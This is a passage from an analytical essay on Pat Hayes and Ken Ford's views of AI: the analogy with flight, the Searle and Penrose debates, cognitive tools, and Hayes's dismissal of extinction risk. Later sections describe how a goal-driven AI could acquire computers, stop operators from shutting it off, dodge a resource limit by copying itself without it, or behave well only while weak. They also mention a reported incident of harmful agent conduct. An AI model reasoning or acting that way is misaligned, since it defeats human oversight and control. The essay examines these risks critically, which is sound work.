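The second premise, that thought has general principles, is harder to test. In aerodynamics it is clear what such a principle looks like. The lift on a wing is

L = ½ · ρ · v² · S · C

where ρ is the density of the air, v the speed through it, S the area of the wing, and C a number that depends mostly on the wing's shape and its angle to the air. In steady level flight, lift equals weight. The Wrights' 1903 aircraft weighed about 340 kg with its pilot, had 47 square metres of wing and flew at about 13 metres a second, so C was about 0.7. A gull weighing 1 kg, with 0.2 square metres of wing, gliding at 10 metres a second, needs a C of about 0.8. The same equation covers both, and a designer can use it before building anything.

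Hayes and Ford thought that computer science played this role for the mind. Ford still held this idea in 2016, when he gave another talk called "On Computational Wings". In the abstract, printed on the Engineering in Medicine and Biology Society's conference page *Kenneth Ford, Ph.D*, he suggested that computation might be the air that lifts the wings of thought. He also cited George Boole and Leibniz, who believed that laws govern human reasoning. But the theory of computation mostly establishes which problems a machine can solve and how the time and memory required grow with the size of the problem. Engineers can't use it to calculate what would make a machine understand a story. AI developers' closest equivalent to the lift equation is the "scaling law", a curve fitted to earlier training runs and used to predict how much better a model will get at predicting text with more data and computing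 power. That is closer to Lilienthal's tables than to a theory of lift. General principles of thought may well exist, but AI developers have made much of their progress without knowing them.

### Language models as a test case

Language models are an awkward case for the analogy with flight because their training begins with imitation. A developer trains a neural network to predict the next fragment of text in an enormous amount of writing, most of it by people. The resulting programs can translate, write software and answer technical questions, although the history of flight might suggest that imitation would produce only the equivalent of glued-on feathers. Training on what people wrote probably also develops some of the skill that went into writing it, because a system that can work out what follows in a proof can predict the next line much more easily. Language models copy people's output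 and have little in common with the anatomy of a brain, whereas the early inventors copied a bird's anatomy.

Later stages of training fit Hayes and Ford's account better. In reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers, the model attempts a problem many times, a program checks each result, and training makes the successful kinds of attempt more likely, whether or not a person would have reasoned the same way. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) was an early public demonstration. The Chinese company DeepSeek applied this method to a language model without first showing it worked examples of reasoning, and the model's accuracy on a hard school mathematics competition rose from 15.6% to 71%. A purer case is DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero, which in 2017 learned Go entirely by playing against itself and won 100 games to none against an earlier version trained on human games.

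Go has exact rules and an undisputed winner, so a machine can learn it without human examples. Nobody has shown that the same would work for conversation or law, and DeepSeek's model had learned from human text before its reinforcement learning began. Imitation therefore gave AI developers a starting point from which to pursue functional goals, which is roughly the role Hayes and Ford allowed it in the early history of flight.

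They also correctly predicted that a system assembled from AI techniques would be "superhumanly accomplished in some ways, curiously inept in others", and thought that disguising this to pass as human would be silly. Language models are uneven in much the same way, and the persona prompt that helped GPT-4.5 pass the Turing Test was such a disguise.

### A definition without people in it

The founders of AI had defined the field by comparison with humans. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Artificial Intelligence* quotes McCarthy's definition, which says machines should behave in ways "that would be called intelligent if a human were so behaving", and a similar one from Marvin Minsky. Hayes and Ford instead defined AI as the use of computation to make machines behave more intelligently or to amplify human intelligence. They said that all parts of computer science belong to AI.

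Hayes and Ford defined AI this broadly to stop researchers from ruling out methods. Their example was machine translation, where one camp represented the meaning of a sentence explicitly and another applied statistics to large collections of text. People described this as a contest between AI and something else. Hayes had spent his career on explicit representation, but he and Ford thought the description made no scientific sense and advised researchers to try anything that seemed plausible. The statistical camp won, and today's language models developed from its methods.

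The definition leaves "intelligently" unexplained and arguably covers spreadsheets. McCarthy's version at least provides something to compare a machine with. Hayes and Ford replied that the science would change what counts as cognitive, as physics changed the meaning of "energy". In *What's Wrong With HAL?*, Ford and Hayes (1997) recommended measuring progress on objective scales for particular tasks, with chess as the model. A similar dispute continues over AGI. In *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research*, Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues (2025) argue that focusing on such a contested idea makes it harder for researchers to choose good goals.

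### The Simon Newcomb Awards

Hayes's objection to copying people did not come from doubt that machines could be intelligent. In the same year as the Turing Test paper, Hayes and Ford (1995), in *The Simon Newcomb Awards*, announced a prize for the silliest published argument against AI. Simon Newcomb was an eminent astronomer who argued, shortly before the Wrights flew, that powered flight was impossible. He pointed out that only speed keeps an aeroplane up, and asked how it could stop. Hayes and Ford answered, "Very carefully." Ford and Hayes (1996), in *The 1996 Simon Newcomb Award*, explained that few subjects were attacked as often or as virulently as AI, and that most of the attacks were ridiculous to anyone with the right technical training.

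One of the first nominees, the computing pioneer Maurice Wilkes, had also used the flight comparison. In a 1968 article excerpted on AZ Quotes, he used the example of flapping wings to warn engineers who looked to animals for ideas. He suggested that the AI approach might be wrong for designing automatic assembly machines.

The rules excluded arguments that Hayes and Ford considered too crude, such as bare assertions that people have intuition and computers don't. They also excluded claims that successful AI would make things worse or lower people's status. Hayes and Ford gave no reason for this second exclusion, but it makes sense in a contest for bad proofs that AI is impossible, since anyone who fears that AI will succeed accepts that it might. Still, listing these claims with the crude arguments suggests that Hayes and Ford had a low opinion of the worry.

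The physicist Roger Penrose won the award for an argument from Gödel's theorem. Kurt Gödel had shown how to construct, for any consistent formal system that includes basic arithmetic, a true sentence that the system cannot prove. Penrose argued that a human mathematician can see that the sentence is true, and therefore is not running an algorithm. Hayes and Ford replied that this works only if the mathematician is consistent and knows it. Gödel's reasoning establishes only that if the system is consistent, then the sentence is true, and a computer can prove that too. To prove the sentence true without this condition, mathematicians would have to establish their own consistency, and by Gödel's second theorem a consistent system of this kind cannot prove its own. Penrose's answer was that mathematicians are in direct contact with a Platonic world of mathematical truths, which comes close to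 assuming the conclusion. Hayes and Ford's objection is strong, though Penrose took such criticisms more seriously than the award suggests and devoted much of his next book, *Shadows of the Mind* (1994), to answering them.

### Searle's Chinese Room

Another winner was the philosopher John Searle, whose Chinese Room (1980) is probably the best-known argument against machine understanding. Searle imagines sitting in a room with a rulebook in English for manipulating Chinese characters. When people outside pass in questions in Chinese, he follows the rules and passes out answers so good that they take him for a native speaker, yet he understands no Chinese. Searle concludes that running a program isn't enough for understanding, because a computer running the same program has nothing that he lacks. Many critics reply that the whole system of man, rulebook and paper understands Chinese. Searle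 answers that if he memorised the rulebook and worked outdoors, he would be the whole system and still wouldn't understand Chinese.

Writers often repeat Hayes's quip that cognitive science is the project of refuting Searle's argument. Hayes made it at a conference at Rochester in the early 1980s, when he was teaching there. Stevan Harnad, who edited the journal that published Searle's paper, recalled in a 2001 essay that Hayes had defined cognitive science as the continuing research programme of showing the argument to be false, and thought he remembered Hayes adding "and silly".

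Hayes also gave a serious reply in "Virtual Symposium on Virtual Mind" (1992), an exchange with Harnad, Donald Perlis and Ned Block. He argued that Searle in the room does not really implement the program. A computer goes through its steps mechanically, but Searle reads the rules, understands them and chooses to obey, so we can't infer anything about a machine from his ignorance of Chinese. Block saw no reason why an implementation with a mind of its own shouldn't count. That seems right, since the same symbols change in the same order either way. Hayes needed another reason to think that mindless steps could produce understanding when deliberate ones could not.

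Searle's position is also more modest than a comparison with Newcomb implies. Newcomb said that aeroplanes would not fly, but Searle never denied that a machine could think, because he regarded the brain as a machine that does. He denied that a program's formal rules are enough to produce thought, just as a simulated storm makes nobody wet. No performance could refute this, so the success of language models doesn't settle it. In the naive physics manifesto, Hayes proposed adding many more axioms as a remedy for symbols that mean something only to the person who typed them. Searle would say that more axioms are only more formal rules.

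Hayes and Ford's award citation gave its highest mock praise to another of Searle's arguments. In 1992 he claimed that the wall behind him could be described as running the word processor WordStar, because its molecules move in so many ways that some pattern among the movements matches the program's steps. He concluded that software exists only in an observer's interpretation. But WordStar would have shown a different letter if the user had pressed a different key, and nothing comparable is true of the wall. Searle conceded in the same book that a stricter definition of computation could rule the wall out, but he maintained that computation would still depend on how an observer interprets it. Hayes and Ford fairly ridicule the wall example but don't address this more difficult claim.

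### Cognitive prostheses

Hayes and Ford wanted AI to build tools that extend a person's thinking, much as a steam shovel extends the muscles. They wrote a column with the philosopher Clark Glymour about such "cognitive prostheses" in AI Magazine, *Vol. 18 No. 3* (1997). Their example in *What's Wrong With HAL?* was Deep Blue, the IBM computer that played the world chess champion Garry Kasparov. They suggested seeing the match as Kasparov against a man who used Deep Blue to choose his moves. The man knew little chess, so the tool was clearly very good. They insisted that Deep Blue was also intelligent, and wrote that such machines "really do think", though without purposes of their own.

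The later term was "cognitive orthoses". In *Cognitive Orthoses*, an editorial in AI Magazine, Ford, Hayes and colleagues (2015) distinguished an orthosis, which corrects or amplifies an ability, from a prosthesis, which replaces a missing one. Eyeglasses are an orthosis that helps people see, but they would never pass a Turing Test for being an eye, and they are useful only if they fit the wearer.

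Deep Blue is an odd example of amplification, because the man who moves its pieces contributes nothing to the chess. A robot arm could replace him and the machine would play exactly as well. Whether AI amplifies people or replaces them seems to depend less on the machine than on how much of the work is left for the person. In *A contribution to the theory and practice of cognitive prostheses*, Neufeld, Callele and colleagues found few published details on how to build such tools, and designed one that gave the user a real part in the work. Their program helps anatomists trace the outlines of organs in scans. It draws the outline as the user moves the mouse, and colours it to show which parts are certain, probable or doubtful. The user can correct a mistake as it happens, or take over and trace by hand.

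Tools may also weaken the abilities they support. IEET, a technology-ethics institute, describes the scientist David Krakauer's distinction between complementary and competitive cognitive tools. An abacus is complementary because people who practise on one often learn to calculate without it, while a pocket calculator is competitive because its users tend to get worse at arithmetic. Krakauer puts most AI in the competitive group.

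There is some recent evidence of this in medicine. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń et al., 2025) covers four Polish clinics that had introduced a system for pointing out possible growths during bowel examinations. It compares examinations that doctors carried out without the system in the three months before its introduction and the three months after. The share in which doctors found at least one precancerous growth fell from 28.4% to 22.4%. The study was not a randomised trial, so a change in patients or workload might explain part of the fall. Trials have generally found that such systems raise detection while they are switched on, so doctors may find more growths with the system but fewer without it than they did before it was introduced.

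Hayes and Ford had partly expected this and didn't mind. They noted in 1997 that people still admire strong bodies, though machines have removed most of their economic value, and that anyone could by then buy near-master chess play for under a hundred dollars. That attitude is reasonable about chess but more worrying in a clinic, where doctors may have to work without the system or recognize when it is wrong.

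### From impossible to dangerous

In the abstract for his 2016 talk, on the EMBS page, Ford wrote that within about a decade critics of AI had moved from "you can't do it" to "we shouldn't do it". He and Hayes had written almost the same line in an editorial they signed the year before, where they added that flight went through the same change. Prominent scientists called flight impossible while the Wrights were already demonstrating it, and by the 1920s people were writing books to demand an international ban.

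This is a weak reply to the new complaint. A failed proof that something is impossible is not evidence that it is safe, and the bombing of cities in the decades after the 1920s showed that people who feared aircraft then had a point. The same critics had not simply changed their story, either. AI Magazine, *Vol. 36 No. 4* (2015), the issue with the editorial on orthoses, opened with a letter calling for research to keep AI robust and beneficial, signed by Stuart Russell, Eric Horvitz and Demis Hassabis, among others, all three of whom had made their careers in AI.

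## Why Hayes put the risk of extinction from AI at zero

Hayes had already answered the charge that AI is dangerous in an email interview published in January 2012, three years before the 2015 editorial. The interviewer, Alexander Kruel, was neither a journalist nor an academic, and was writing to AI researchers to learn what they thought of the risks. *XiXiDu's AI Risk Interview Series* (Gyrodiot, 2020) reproduces his standard email, which describes an informal interview for the community blog LessWrong.

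Kruel published Hayes's answers with those of Brandon Rohrer, a roboticist at Sandia National Laboratories, and Tim Finin, a computer scientist at the University of Maryland. He asked all three how likely "badly done AI" was to cause human extinction, by which he meant an AGI that could modify itself and that nobody had proved safe. Hayes wrote, "Zero. The whole idea is ludicrous." Rohrer said less than 1% and called his answers wild guesses. Finin said 0.001, or 0.1%.

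Hayes's tone was unusual, but his conclusion was close to the majority's. AI Impacts' *Kruel AI Interviews* reports that most of the 37 interviewees thought extinction implausible. Paul Cohen said "near zero" and Peter Gacs near 1%, while Pei Wang doubted that it made sense to speak of probability. Michael Dyer, however, thought that humans were certain to lose their dominance and would survive only if "our robot masters" kept some of them around. These were the researchers who chose to reply. Eleven others, who appear anonymously below Hayes's answers, mostly said that they didn't want to speculate or didn't know enough. Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom got much higher numbers from a survey in 2012–2014. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Updated Look At Long-Term AI Risks*, technical researchers in that survey put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI, a broader category than extinction,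 at around 7%.

### What a zero means

Kruel asked what would happen if somebody built a self-modifying AGI. Someone might think there is a one-in-1,000 chance that anybody will ever build such a system, and a 50% chance that it would kill everyone if built. That person would put the overall risk at one in 2,000, but should answer Kruel's question with 50%.

Hayes seems to have denied both that the AI in Kruel's question would ever exist and that it would cause human extinction. On the first point, he told Kruel that nobody had ever demonstrated useful self-modification and that "human-level intelligence" was not a meaningful idea. On the second, he said that a machine more intelligent than any human could be entirely harmless. Only the second point bears on the probability Kruel asked for. Other interviewees separated the two issues more clearly. Nils Nilsson, one of the founders of AI research,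 gave a 90% chance that an AI able to do most human jobs would make itself vastly superhuman within five years, but only a 0.01% chance of extinction this century.

A literal zero is a much stronger answer than Finin's. By Bayes' rule, new evidence multiplies the odds of a hypothesis by how much likelier the evidence is if the hypothesis is true than if it is false:

new odds = old odds × strength of the evidence

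Finin's probability of 0.001 corresponds to odds of 1 to 999. If he saw evidence that was 100 times more likely in a world where badly made AI kills everyone than in one where it doesn't, the odds would rise to 100 to 999 and the probability to about 0.09. Someone who started at 1%, the top of Rohrer's range, would end up at about 50%. Someone who started at zero would stay there whatever the evidence, because zero multiplied by any number is zero.

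Hayes probably didn't mean exactly zero. When Kruel asked whether people were aware enough of the risks, Hayes replied that the actual risks were "negligible", and one reader of the interview suggested that many people say zero when they mean a very small number. It would be unfair to treat an offhand answer in an email interview as a precise probability. But whether a small risk is negligible depends on what is at stake. With eight billion people alive, a one-in-a-million chance of extinction amounts to 8,000 expected deaths, so anyone who wants to ignore the risk has to say roughly how small it is and why.

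History also gives some reason to be careful about putting a risk at zero. MIT Technology Review's *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence* recalls that Lord Rutherford, the leading nuclear physicist of his day, dismissed energy from atoms as "moonshine" on 11 September 1933. Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction less than 24 hours later. Hayes and Ford had told much the same story about Simon Newcomb and the aeroplane to embarrass people who called AI impossible. One mistake doesn't show that experts are usually wrong to dismiss something, but it is odd that Hayes applied the lesson to whether AI is possible and not to whether it could cause extinction.

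### Intelligence without a scale

Kruel had also asked when machines would reach human-level intelligence. Hayes refused to give a date. He wrote that machines had been superhuman in some ways for years, and in others were less than human, or rather "non-human". He thought intelligence was too complicated to measure on a single scale, the way sea level is measured.

Recent tests support him on this. For "Humanity's First Exam", Kelly and colleagues (November 2026) collected 544 questions that people find easy, starting from questions that some model had got wrong. The five best models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try, but averaged 86% when they had to be right every time across repeated tries and small changes to the question. Most of their mistakes were in visual perception. In *Language models can notice an impossible engineering problem* (2026), 11 of 13 models solved at least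 45 of 52 standard engineering problems, yet models could notice that a problem was impossible and still report that they had solved it.

People's abilities are uneven too. In *FlowBench* (2026), a test of spatial reasoning about scenes in which something moves, GPT-6 Astra beat people by 7 percentage points on questions about relative position, such as which object is closer, and by 14 on questions about whether things are within a certain distance. The comparison is rough because the people and the model answered different sets of questions. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) warns that, in any such comparison, failing a test does not prove that a model lacks an ability, since people often get instructions and practice that models do not.

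None of this makes machines safe. Suppose there are only two abilities, each scored out of ten. A machine with scores of 9 and 3 and a person with 6 and 6 have no natural order, as Hayes said. But if the machine improves to 9 and 7, it is ahead of the person in both, and we can see that without a single scale. A machine also doesn't have to be ahead in everything to be dangerous. A system that could design a pandemic virus would be a serious threat even if it couldn't read a clock. Bengio writes in *FAQ on Catastrophic AI Risks* that "greater intelligence over more domains increases the risks". That claim is about machines accumulating particular abilities, so it doesn't depend on marking a human level on a single scale.

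Kruel's questions moved in this direction. On LessWrong wiki's *Talk:Interview series on risks from AI*, he says he changed them twice after asking readers for suggestions. In the last version, he asks when AI will roughly match or surpass people, "perhaps unevenly", in programming, engineering, mathematics and science. Hayes could not have dismissed that wording for assuming a single scale, and it names the abilities most relevant to worries about machines improving themselves.

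### Artificial humans

Hayes's answer was "never" if "human-level" meant an accurate copy of a human being or personality. He thought such a machine was close to technically impossible and, more importantly, pointless, because people are not in short supply. His example was HAL, the spaceship's computer in the film *2001*, which failed in its mission because it was too human and had a nervous breakdown. He called this "bad engineering" and contrasted HAL with a self-driving car, which is nothing like an artificial person but doesn't get tired or distracted. He told Kruel that real AI researchers were not trying to build artificial people.

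Hayes underestimated the demand for machines with personalities. Companies such as Replika and Character.AI have sold simulated friends, partners and fictional characters to large numbers of users, even though the world is full of people. These companions are far from accurate copies of a human being, so his "never" may still hold, but they show he was wrong to argue that nobody would have a use for one.

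The leading laboratories have a different aim, which Hayes's argument doesn't address. OpenAI's 2018 charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Such systems could replace human workers without resembling them. Some people already had this aim when Hayes replied to Kruel. Shane Legg, another of Kruel's interviewees, had co-founded DeepMind in 2010 to build general AI, and regarded AI as the greatest threat to human survival. Hayes was right that serious researchers weren't trying to build HAL, but the worry about extinction doesn't depend on their building a machine like that.

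### Learning and self-improvement

Kruel asked how likely a human-level AGI was to modify itself into something massively more intelligent within hours, days or five years. Finin gave one chance in 10,000 for hours or days and one in 100 for five years. Hayes again said zero. He conceded that machine learning was common, but said a learning machine is "the same thing after it has learnt something as it was before". He thought learning makes machines, like people, better informed without making them more intelligent.

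The distinction makes sense for a program that adds facts to a database, but it is much harder to apply to a neural network. Before training, a language model produces gibberish, and afterwards it can write software, though the program that does the learning hasn't changed. DeepSeek's model became far better at competition mathematics through reinforcement learning, without a textbook or worked solutions. One could say the model had become better informed about how to reason, but then the distinction is little help in judging what the machine can do.

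Hayes's argument also covers only one way AI might improve itself. Even if a system never becomes more intelligent by learning, it can learn how to design AI systems and then help build a better one. People learn medicine without changing their brains much, and can then cure diseases that killed their grandparents. An anonymous researcher in the same instalment had a better reason for scepticism. A great many people had worked on AI for decades without producing the equivalent of a single human. The natural reply is that a human-level program could be copied thousands of times and run faster than a person, but how much that would help is an open question.

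Google DeepMind has given conflicting evidence on whether AI is speeding up its progress. "Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet" (Decrypt, October 2026) reported that the laboratory had found no significant speed-up, though AI wrote most of its production code. About 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute, and the laboratory attributed an unusually strong model to more computing power and organisational investment. But in an interview published on 29 November, Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the laboratory's leaders, called recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps to build its successors, a major factor in its recent gains ("Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases", The News International, November 2026).

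The two statements are hard to reconcile, though they may be about different things. AI can contribute a lot to research without making research as a whole much faster. If writing code takes half of a project's time and AI makes it ten times faster, the project still takes 55% of the original time, because the experiments and decisions are no faster. Progress may also be getting harder, so that AI's help only keeps the pace steady. Either way, Hayes's zero for hours or days looks much more defensible than his zero for five years. Developers are already using AI to build better AI, and it remains uncertain how quickly the improvements add up.

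### The unworldly boffin

In the argument most relevant to Kruel's question, Hayes saw no reason why a manufactured system should have any emotional attitude to people, "friendly or unfriendly", or any lust for power, unless somebody set out to give it one. He asked Kruel to imagine "an unworldly boffin", British slang for a scientist, who wants only to be left alone to think and answers whatever questions people ask. He thought a superintelligent question-answering machine would be like that, with no ambition and no means of changing the world even if it had some.

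This idea goes back to a footnote in the 1995 paper on the Turing Test. Hayes and Ford were discussing what they called the HAL vision of AI, the hope that anyone who could build a human intelligence could make it superhuman by giving it a better processor and more memory. They suggested that people who feared such machines were imagining one with "superhuman political ambition" and a weakness for human moral temptations. They allowed that building such a machine "might indeed be unwise", but nobody had to build it. They treated the danger as something a designer would add to intelligence on purpose.

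Readers of the interview objected that a machine doesn't need to dislike people to harm them. They called an AI "unfriendly" if it merely didn't care about people, which is how Hayes had described his boffin. One reader pointed out that a boffin who doesn't know an answer does research, and that a machine that cared only about answering questions would try to get more computers as soon as someone asked it a difficult one.

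Steve Omohundro had made a general version of this argument in "The Basic AI Drives" (2008), and Bostrom developed it in "The Superintelligent Will" (2012). Bostrom argued that almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any final goal, and that very different final goals give an agent reasons to pursue the same intermediate ones, such as staying in operation and acquiring resources. Suppose a machine's only goal is to answer a hard question correctly. It has a 60% chance of succeeding with its present computers and a 90% chance with a thousand more, so if it chooses the plan most likely to succeed, it will try to get the extra computers. If there is also a 20% chance that its operators will switch it off before it finishes, its chance of success falls from 90% to 72%, which gives it a reason to stop them that doesn't depend on emotions or attitudes to people.

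The argument assumes a machine that considers every possible plan and ignores the effort and resources each would take. One reader remarked that being dictator of the Earth would make it easier to get a tasty meal every day, but people who like tasty meals don't try to become dictator because there are much easier ways to get them. Another sketched a safer street-lighting system, whose goal would be the quality of the light minus a penalty that rose ever more steeply with the resources it used. The light would only have to stay within an acceptable range, and only the next five years would count. Such a system might consider the danger of asteroids but would soon stop, because thinking also uses resources.

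A third reader asked what would stop the machine from building a copy of itself without the penalty and letting the copy use the resources. The designer answered that a machine able to make such plans would already understand what counts as using resources. That answer doesn't seem sufficient, because a machine can understand what its designers meant by "resources" and still pursue the goal they gave it. But the exchange does show that the conclusion that humans would go extinct depends on how the goal is set up, and doesn't follow from intelligence and indifference alone.

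Hayes's description of the boffin is also ambiguous. He said that it had "no intentions or desires", but also that it wanted to be left alone to think. If it wants to think, Bostrom's argument applies, since people might interrupt it or use the electricity it needs. If it really wants nothing, the argument does not apply and the boffin may be safe. In "Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks", Yoshua Bengio and colleagues (2025) propose building roughly this kind of machine. Their "Scientist AI" would form theories about the world and answer questions with an estimate of its uncertainty, but would have no goals and take no actions. They think that researchers would have to work hard to achieve this, whereas Hayes expected machines to turn out this way unless somebody decided otherwise.

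Developers have mostly decided otherwise and sell agents, models that carry out long tasks by themselves, because customers want the work done and not just described. These agents can use the internet, write and run programs, and send messages, so machines no longer lack the means to act. "Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident" (UK AI Security Institute, October 2026) described harmful conduct by one such agent during a test. That conduct fell far short of causing extinction, but it happened without anyone having to give the agent a lust for power.

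Hayes was right to warn against reading human feelings into machines. *Agentic Large Language Models* describes an opposite mistake, dismissing a capacity because a machine doesn't achieve it in a recognisably human way. The boffin argument comes close to this mistake by treating a lack of human ambition as a lack of anything that could have the same effects.

Even a machine that only answers questions could be dangerous if someone misused it, and another of Hayes's answers makes this hard for him to deny. When Kruel asked whether AI was a greater threat than advanced nanotechnology, Hayes said no, because nanotechnology could change the physical environment and AI could not. But someone could ask a superintelligent machine how to build that nanotechnology. The machine would need no ambition or means of acting of its own, because the person asking would supply both.

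Hayes's greatest worry for the next century was global warming. He didn't expect it to drive humanity extinct, but thought the present global civilisation might not survive it. So he was prepared to take a threat seriously when he could see the physical process behind it.

### The email about AIXI

Some readers wondered whether Hayes dismissed self-improving AI because he didn't know the theoretical work on it. Kruel wrote back to ask, and Hayes said that he did. The best-known example is AIXI, Marcus Hutter's mathematical description of an ideal agent. AIXI considers every computer program that could have produced what it has observed so far, and gives each one a weight that halves with every extra bit of length:

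weight of a program = 2^(−length in bits)

A program ten bits longer than another counts about a thousandth as much. AIXI chooses the action with the highest expected reward across all these programs. No real computer can do this exactly, because there are infinitely many programs and no general way to tell which will finish.

Hayes regarded this as background theory that had little to do with AI in practice and would not cause a sudden leap. He has been mostly right about that, since today's language models came from training large neural networks, not from attempts to approximate AIXI. His other remarks have aged badly. He wrote that "GAI", as some readers called general AI, had achieved nothing, and he strongly suspected that it existed only because its supporters were frustrated that experts in real AI didn't share their fears. Within a few years, companies that openly aimed at general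 AI were building the most capable systems in the world.

### A current version of the sceptical case

Hayes does not appear to have said anything in public about AI risk or language models since 2022. The closest thing to a current defence of his position is "AI as Normal Technology" (2025), an essay by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor. Like Hayes, they distrust the idea of a single scale of intelligence. They prefer to talk about power, meaning the ability to change one's surroundings. They argue that humans get most of their power from technology rather than from their brains, and that AI can add to that power. They expect AI to transform the economy over decades, as electricity did, because organisations are slow to change how they work and rightly slow to trust new systems with anything dangerous.

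Narayanan and Kapoor can answer the street-lighting example in a way that Hayes never did. If a system took its instructions literally enough to sacrifice people to keep a lamp burning, it would cause trouble in small matters first, and nobody would then put it in charge of large ones. That is plausible when a system's faults are visible and its owners can wait. It is less reassuring if a system behaves well only while it has little power, or if competition pushes companies to skip the early stages. Narayanan and Kapoor do not claim that the risk is zero. They recommend making society more resilient so that it can cope with accidents and misuse that nobody predicted.
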